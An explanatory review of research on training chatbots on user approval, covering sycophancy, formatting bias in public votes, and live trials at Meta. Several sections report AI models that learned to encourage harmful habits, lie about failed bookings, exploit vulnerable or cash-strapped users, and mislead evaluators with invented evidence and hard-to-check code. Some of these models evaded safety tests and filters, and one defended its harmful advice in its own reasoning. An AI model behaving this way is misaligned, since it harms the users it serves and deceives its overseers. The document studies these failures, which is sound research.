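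*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) is a small study of chatbots that prepare people for an online discussion. Average trust was highest for a balanced bot (5.5), followed by one that reinforced the user's opinion (5.2) and one that opposed it (4.6). The balanced and reinforcing bots both scored significantly higher than the opposing bot.

Most of these results are consistent with ratings that rise steeply as answers move from opposing the user to mildly supporting them, then level off at roughly the amount of flattery that commercial chatbots already have. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have settled near the level users like best. They sent their opening messages to 102 other models, and all of them raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no upward trend since 2024. The subject also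 seems to matter. Someone deciding on an investment wants to get it right, whereas someone describing a row with a partner may want comfort first.

If ratings do flatten in this way, the covariance between flattery and approval is close to zero for today's models, so weak training on ratings should not make them much more flattering on average. But a developer who tried to make a model more candid would see its ratings fall, because ratings rise steeply with flattery when flattery is low. Preferences also differ between people. In the experiment with three AIs, 45.4% of participants picked one that did not flatter them.

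### Length and formatting in public votes

Public comparison sites have collected far more judgements than any of these experiments. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best known site, which was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. The site compares the same models on many different questions, but their answers differ in length, layout and content at once, so researchers must estimate the effect of any one feature rather than measure it by changing that feature alone.

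*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) made such estimates for compar:IA, a French site of the same kind, from 137,113 contests between 116 models. When the researchers analysed each feature alone, bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning, headers with 22% and lists with 17%. These features tend to appear together, and when the researchers analysed them jointly, the figures fell to 19% for bold, 9% for headers and 7% for lists. A 19% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to about 54%. Emoji had a smaller but still significant association, and code blocks had no detectable one.

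Arena's remedy is a statistical adjustment called style control, which has been the default view of its ranking since May 2025. As *RSI Arena* (2026) describes it, the model of the votes has one term for how strong each model is and another for how its answers look:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (r_A - r_B) + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)$$

Here $r$ is a model's strength and $z$ lists four features of its answer: length and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. The weights $\gamma$ are estimated from the votes, and setting them to zero gives the ordinary ranking. With the weights included, $r$ estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and layout. On the French site, a similar adjustment for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models.

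Arena's adjustment covers four features, which don't include emoji, a confident tone or flattery. Whatever advantage these bring stays in the rating, except where it correlates with length or layout. The adjustment can also remove too much. If an answer is long because it covers a case that the other one missed, voters may be rewarding its completeness, but the formula attributes part of that reward to style. The adjustment changes only the published ranking, so a reward model trained on the raw votes is still trained on the voters' preference for bold text.

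Lambert, in *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his book on RLHF, suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to people who judge quickly. As a counterexample, he cites Meta's Llama 3 models, which did extremely well on Arena. He attributes this to a more entertaining personality and to answers that were shorter than those of other models at the time. He also considers style part of an answer's quality, since a well-organised explanation is easier to use than the same facts in one block. A preference for lists or headers becomes a problem mainly when raters take tidy layout as a sign that the content is right.

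### Errors that raters miss

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people can tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, had a model write two kinds of reply to a user who believed it. One kind corrected the user and explained the mistake, and the other agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet.

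The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, as measured by the probability Claude 2 gave to the misconception being true. This fits the prediction that ratings reward accuracy where people can check it. The setting was easier than real use because the crowdworkers did not hold the false belief themselves, but also harder because the errors were picked from thousands of attempts, which ordinary models do not do.

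An answer's rating seems to depend on its explanation as well as its truth. Claude 2's reward model, which had learned partly from human choices, scored a persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

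Research on persuasion suggests that an answer containing many factual claims can be convincing without being accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people discussed politics with models that followed randomly assigned instructions on how to argue. The researchers counted the checkable claims made under each set of instructions and compared the counts with participants' attitudes afterwards. Models were more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more claims, and methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims also predicted how persuasive human debaters were, and that limiting how much the AI could write made it only as persuasive as they were.

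These experiments measured changes of opinion, and people can change their minds without liking the answer that persuaded them. Still, users deciding whether to press thumbs-up, like listeners in a debate, can quickly notice that an answer is full of specific facts but need time to check them.

Warmer answers can also contain more errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models trained on answers that a language model had rewritten to sound more caring. The language model was told to express empathy, reassure users and validate their feelings, while adding little length, using no emoji or new formatting, and keeping every factual detail. The models trained on these answers still made more mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong.

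Ratings that favoured warmth could therefore lower accuracy even if no user liked errors, as in the earlier example of flattering answers that were right less often. This argument is weakest in assuming that ratings favour warmth, because a warm tone alone did not raise them in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. But the warm models learned to validate feelings as well as to sound friendly, which is closer to the support that people in several of these studies rewarded.

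Naveed and Fain also tested their four versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the unmodified model on 59.6% and the most flattering version on 8.7%. People had rated the most flattering version 0.81 points higher for respect than the objective one, but they had discussed policy questions with it and had seen none of these errors. Their ratings show that people can approve of a model without noticing a serious fault, but not that they prefer wrong answers.

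### Paid participants and people who volunteer a rating

In nearly all of these experiments, participants were paid. Those in the live conflict study received $4 for a 20-minute survey, had to complete eight rounds of conversation and wrote down their impressions of the AI before rating it. A user at home who dislikes the first reply can close the app, and the company may never get a rating. Paid participants also have less reason to keep talking once the task is done. Naveed and Fain's discussions averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges for all four versions, which is weak evidence of how long people would talk to them by choice.

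Letting users choose whether to rate an answer changes the result even if their opinions stay the same. Suppose plain and flattering answers each satisfy 80% of users, and dissatisfied users rate 1% of the time. Satisfied users also rate 1% of plain answers, but they rate 3% of flattering ones because flattery makes them want to say thank you. A paid experiment in which everyone rates would show no difference. In the live product, 80% of ratings for plain answers would be thumbs-up, compared with 92% for flattering answers. Flattering answers would also get three times as many positive reactions per answer shown, which is the basis used in Meta's reward model for hearts.

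Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence on whether it matters who judges the replies. They compared HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers chose replies as if the request were their own, with votes by Chatbot Arena's visitors and with Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements by annotators in five countries. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

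| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, Arena's volunteers favoured agreement slightly less than the crowdworkers did, but they favoured it far more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter and when the stakes were high. This would fit with people being less willing to accept disagreement about their own conflicts than about a stranger's, and it gives some support to Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward more sycophancy. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies. In Arena, the two replies usually come from different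 models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

Arena's visitors also differ from typical users. They come to compare models and see two answers side by side, whereas most people who press thumbs-up have seen only one answer and do not know what they would have learned from a more candid one.

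## Training experiments that optimise for approval

Training experiments test how a model changes when a developer repeatedly trains it on approval. Rating experiments can't show this because they compare finished answers. Most training experiments use other language models in place of users, because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on people with addictions until it told them what they like to hear. Some researchers then ask real people to judge the results.

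### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained for safety, and built four settings in which they expected trouble. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write thousands of opening situations for each setting.

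| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking worked, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Play down the harm, so that more users go ahead |
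| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals their own opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round of training, the model held 160 conversations of one or two replies each. Another language model played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The ten conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up, the ten with the lowest counted as thumbs-down, and the rest went unused. Williams and colleagues chose this method because the simulated users were very bad at giving thumbs only occasionally when asked to. They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the thumbs data that companies have. The updated model started the next round, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

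The original model behaved well apart from some bad advice in one setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace. The trained model praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. In the booking setting, it sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. These are cases of reward hacking because the model raised its ratings in ways that did not help the user.

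The same behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. They also emerged under a simpler algorithm that learned only from the best conversations, although more slowly and less reliably. But some of the settings are artificial. The booking tool always fails, and in action-advice the risky choice always turns out pleasant, which raises the user's later ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce these behaviours, but not how often it would in a real product.

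### Why a small minority of users can be enough

Not everyone who confides in a chatbot probably wants encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still advising everyone else properly.

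So few users could matter partly because of how the researchers picked training examples. Only one conversation in 16 became a positive example, so if every gameable user gave a top rating, this 2% of users would supply up to 32% of the positive examples. A company that trains on its most enthusiastic feedback could give a small group of enthusiasts similar influence.

The deeper reason is that the reward depends on the context. The selection formula applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes whatever the user has revealed. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything in the conversation $x$, that the user is gameable. Suppose gameable users rate a harmful answer $a$ points above a good one, and other users rate it $b$ points below. The harmful answer's expected advantage is

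$$\Delta(x) = q(x)\,a - \big(1-q(x)\big)\,b$$

Training makes harmful answers more common in contexts where $\Delta$ is positive, that is, where $q > b/(a+b)$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, the threshold is two thirds. If the model can't tell users apart, $q$ is 0.02 for everyone and the harmful answer lowers the rating by 3.88 points on average, so training suppresses it. If the model can identify gameable users with certainty from the background notes, the harmful answer gains 2 points with each of them, however rare they are. The policy with the highest average rating then gives the harmful answer only to gameable users.

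A less certain cue can also be enough, but if gameable users are rare, very few other users can share it. Suppose 90% of gameable users and 0.5% of others use a certain phrase. If 2% of all users are gameable, someone who uses the phrase has a 79% chance of being gameable, which is above the threshold. If 5% of other users use it rather than 0.5%, the chance falls to 27% and the model should give people who use the phrase good advice.

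The cue that identifies gameable users doesn't have to relate to gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable, and the background notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with notes about gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups sent identical first messages, so the model had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, who had never rewarded such behaviour.

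Paid annotators usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. Users write their own prompts, which can contain cues about who they are, and some chatbots also remember earlier conversations. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained saw earlier turns of the conversation, which could be enough to pick up such cues.

A small group of users can also change the answers that everyone else gets. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback, from users with no special access, was enough to make a model spread false information to all users. By contrast, the model that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful answers only to the people who liked them.

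### What standard tests and filters missed

A developer would normally test a model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and a common test of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that include the user's own guess. In the other, it gives feedback on a poem, argument or solution that the user says they like or dislike. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users no longer scored differently from the original model.

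The tests probably didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. A quiz question gives no sign that the user depends on the model's approval. It is less likely that the models had learned something too narrow to appear anywhere else, because the harmful behaviour carried over to new topics and sometimes to a different setting, and the model trained on action-advice consistently lied about bookings.

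Newer tests of manipulation come closer to real use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. A test with ordinary participants could still miss a model that misbehaves with one person in fifty, unless the researchers deliberately recruited such people or analysed them separately.

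Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

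In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones. Users also preferring the more encouraging answers among those that pass the filter would explain this. Each round of training would then move the model closer to the limit of what the filter allows, and no single conversation it checks would account for the change.

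In booking-assistance and action-advice, the filter missed subtle nudges. It stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by gently raising doubts about the weather. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had access to the failed bookings, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. With the filter in place, training rewarded answers that pleased the user and passed the judge, including these doubts.

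Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasons before replying, it almost always defended its harmful encouragement as good for the user.

### Tests on other models

Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024, so the result might not apply to larger models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, leaving out bookings. Half the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful each model's answers were to them than to the other users.

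Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in action-advice and political-questions (0.81 and 0.72). When Eshuijs and colleagues told the model in action-advice that it was a therapist, the tendency for larger models to do worse disappeared. The results came close to those in therapy-talk only when gameable users also stopped writing in a more approval-seeking style than other users. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone without such a warning, which is the usual situation for a general-purpose chatbot.

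Safety training offered some protection. Chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitation in therapy-talk, while two models of the same size without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks tested could not predict which models would become exploitative. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which predicted exploitation well in action-advice but not in therapy-talk.

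The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five answers to each prompt and compared them, so the model could only learn harmful behaviour that it already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst conversations from a large pool, which can turn up a rare harmful answer that one user loved. Live thumbs data is more like this pool, since users normally rate one answer at a time and the company collects ratings from many people.

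More recent models can target vulnerable people without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer the customer towards the option the model did not normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials without the instruction. When given the instruction, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as the reason.

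Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble as an argument. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the only one that rarely complied (at most 2.1% of replies). Among the nine open models, the instruction increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said they were short of money than for customers who said they were not. Customers who admitted knowing little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who knew more.

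The targeting in this study came from an instruction, so the study is not evidence about user feedback. It shows that most of these models can already recognise a vulnerability and use it, and training on approval would only have to reward them for doing so. Jiang and colleagues also found that language models without special training were poor at spotting exploitative replies, with an average accuracy of at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is consistent with the trouble Williams and colleagues had with their filter.

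### Competing for simulated buyers, voters and readers

Advertisements, speeches and posts compete with visible rivals, whereas a chatbot's answer normally does not. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win such contests. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

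For each source, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each commented on both versions and chose the one they would buy, vote for or like. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the version the majority chose. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the comments.

El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new sources per task. They report the gain as the trained model's win rate minus 50%. The 7.5% "engagement boost" in their abstract therefore means that simulated readers chose the trained model's post 57.5% of the time. The study did not measure clicks or time spent reading.

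To measure harm, GPT-4o checked each message for particular problems. The table shows the results for text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

| Task and problem | Qwen: contests won | Qwen: messages with the problem | Llama: contests won | Llama: messages with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
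| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0% | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 54.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

The abstract's figures for sales and elections combine gains and harms from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. The sales increase comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama after text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning,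 which raised votes by only 2.4 points. The social media figures come from a single run.

Many of the changes are also small in absolute terms. The number of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, which is more than chance would normally produce. The number of its pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The evidence for an overall increase is stronger than the evidence for most of the individual changes, because problems became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and problem. The two exceptions both involve disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

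To detect disinformation, GPT-4o checked only whether a message contained numbers or statistics that were missing from the source. In one example, a post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The results suggest that simulated readers sometimes reward invented detail, but the check doesn't measure overall accuracy. It would miss a made-up quotation, and it would flag a correct figure that the model writing the message took from its training data.

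El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, but the average change in election disinformation was zero and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Populist language rose in every combination of model, training method and audience. The check for populism looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one case, a "defender of our Constitution" became an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Of these experiments, this result is the closest to the research on moral outrage, and it agrees with the finding that such language spreads. However, the simulated voters were choosing a candidate, and people who want advice from a chatbot may not like the same rhetoric.

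### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' answers from before and after training. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers knew the correct result in every case, so they could tell whether people approved of right answers or merely convincing ones.

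They trained one version of the first model with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

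| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but the trained models' answers became harder to judge. The reading model invented more believable evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made errors hard to find by reading. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluators' first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The evaluators had not become careless, since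 they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than a fault in the training process.

These results qualify the prediction that ratings reward accuracy where people can check it. The programmers could run the code and had ten minutes to do so, but they relied on a few simple tests, and training favoured programs that passed simple tests. The effect of ratings therefore depends on how people actually check an answer, and a user who glances at a reply and presses thumbs-up checks much less than these evaluators did. But a programmer who uses the code at work will discover some errors later, and a company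 that waits for that evidence has a better signal than the one Wen and colleagues used.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Most of these experiments depend on language models to rate answers as people would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 165 customer-service tasks. 451 people, three for each task, and 31 simulated users dealt with the same AI agent and then rated it. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to try something else without complaining. They also gave higher ratings than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale.

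Training depends on how ratings differ between answers, so errors in those differences would affect it, but rating every answer too highly by the same amount would not. Eshuijs and colleagues found that their simulated users gave higher ratings to advice that included questions to the user, whereas real users at Meta tended not to reward clarifying questions. The settings differ, but a model trained on the simulated users' ratings might learn a habit that real users dislike.

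Experiments with simulated users also don't capture who gives feedback. Williams and colleagues assigned a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one conversation in eight, choosing those the simulated users felt most strongly about. Real users rate far fewer answers, and not always the ones they feel most strongly about.

Whether training on simulated users pleases real people seems to depend on the simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant with different simulated users and asked 283 people to compare the results. Training with a language model merely told to act as a user made no difference, with people preferring the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. They preferred it 58% of the time when the simulator had learned from real users' messages. The studies by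 Williams and colleagues and by El and Zou both used the first kind of simulator, and some of El and Zou's 20 personas were film characters.

El and Zou checked one of their results with real people. For 49 products, 38 participants compared a sales pitch by the original Llama with one by the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated buyers. A reaction to a single sales pitch may be easier to simulate than a conversation, where errors in the simulated user's behaviour can build up. The agreement may be less precise than it looks, because El and Zou's significance test treated the 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches.

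The check also provides little evidence about deception. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained a misrepresentation, so a set of 49 would include one or two. People preferred the trained model's writing, but their choices can't show whether they would reward false claims. El and Zou did not test the election or social media results on people.

Williams and colleagues rely less on their simulation, because their argument requires only that a few real users sometimes reward harmful support. That is plausible, since participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel. It is less certain that such users press the thumbs-up button often enough to affect training, or that their messages distinguish them clearly enough from other users.

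## Live trials with real users at Meta and other companies

Several companies have trained models on their users' reactions and then tested those models on live traffic. These trials need no simulated users, and the people in them are using the product for their own purposes. But only a company with a large product can run such a trial, and it decides which results to publish.

### Training Meta AI on heart reactions

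The trial by Han and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of user feedback. They trained three versions of Meta AI from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
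| Hearts per million responses (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in response length | – | +1% | −2% |

Real users therefore gave more hearts to models trained to earn them. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.7% to 19% for the smaller increase and from 19% to 37% for the larger one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. If the standard errors were just 9% larger, the smaller increase would no longer be statistically significant, but the larger one clearly would be.

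The reward model had predicted somewhat larger increases, of 18% and 33%. The shortfall is within the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Before the trial, Han and colleagues had compared the reward model's scores for ten earlier versions of Meta AI with the hearts those versions received, and found a correlation of 0.95. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the comparison could not show whether the predictions would hold for a model that had. The trial suggests they hold fairly well at these weights.

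Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the strongly trained one. These percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the usual pairwise loss, annotators would choose the answer from the model without the heart reward about 56% of the time against the strongly trained version, which scored 0.25 points lower, and about 52% of the time against the moderate version, which scored 0.07 points lower.

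Han and colleagues report that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so this fall doesn't show that users prefer unhelpful answers. They attribute it to competition between the two goals. The KL penalty limits how much the model can change, so changes that earn hearts leave less room for changes that improve helpfulness. Hearts and safety tended to conflict. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points at the lower weight and no further at the higher one.

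### What the heart reward changed

The most visible change was in tone. Staff who read the answers found them more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier also rated them more positive. Length hardly changed. Han and colleagues had made sure that the reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

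These results, from ordinary users of a live product, support the prediction that approval favours warmth and enthusiasm. They can't show whether enthusiasm gets more approval than gentle kindness, since no version of the model was trained to be calm and kind. Hearts may also favour warmth more than another button would, because a heart is a sign of affection. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a working formula and keep hearts for a kind word.

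The trained models also said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they end a chat. The strongly trained model learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time. The moderately trained model answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, but Han and colleagues did not see it repeat its farewells.

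The farewells are the clearest case of reward hacking in the trial, but they account for little of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" earns twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% raises the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, most likely the change in tone.

Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model without the heart reward. In one comparison, a user said their day was going badly, and the original reply ended by asking what was on their mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart left out this question and added a reassurance that tough times are temporary and a list of places to seek help. A question invites the user to keep talking, so here a reward for approval discouraged something that a reward for engagement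 would probably encourage. Han and colleagues suggest that such habits may gain approval in the short term but reduce long-term engagement, though they report no results on conversation length or return visits.

A stock farewell has almost no novelty, so its success fits the prediction that novelty matters less for approval than for engagement. The fit is loose because the trial did not compare familiar answers with surprising ones.

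The evidence on accuracy is less direct. Han and colleagues read responses that had received hearts and found warm messages, friendly endings and factual answers that users seemed to take as correct. But the reward model trained on these reactions was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses. They concluded that it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

Users may not have noticed errors, or may have reacted the same way when they did. The reward model could also be at fault, since with only 8 billion parameters it may have lacked the knowledge to identify false answers even if users reliably withheld hearts from them. The yes/no format of the labels is a less likely cause. In a separate test on an Anthropic dataset, a reward model trained on yes/no labels for unrelated conversations was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained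 on pairs.

Whatever the cause, training on this reward puts little pressure on a model to become more accurate. Han and colleagues did not report the factual accuracy of the three versions, so it is unknown whether accuracy fell along with the helpfulness score.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Nie and colleagues spent much longer following a different Meta product, in which users create AI characters and chat with them, mostly for entertainment and company. The team built seven versions of the model before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by the following spring. It compared each of those eight with its predecessor in a week-long A/B test.

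The table shows the change in breadth (how regularly people engaged) and depth (how much they engaged if they engaged at all). The last two columns show how often the main reward model, trained on annotators' choices, scored the new version's response above the old one's, with one column for prompts from public users and the other for prompts from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model win rate, public prompts | Reward model win rate, internal prompts |
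|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (not significant) | +3.5% (not significant) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% (not significant) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% (not significant) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (not significant) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

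Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight public versions increased both measures, but by these figures only six did. The overall trend is still clearly upward.

This is only a partial test of training on user feedback, because most of the reward came from paid annotators, who ranked responses by how engaging they found them. Users' conversations supplied many of the prompts, their predicted reactions helped rank training examples, and their behaviour in the A/B tests showed which versions and methods increased engagement. The choice of prompts mattered, since depth was 10.6% higher when the team trained the same model on conversations with the latest version instead of older ones.

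Many of the gains may also have had little to do with style. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and that feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. In version 10, the chatbot began to offer pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of that version's added engagement.

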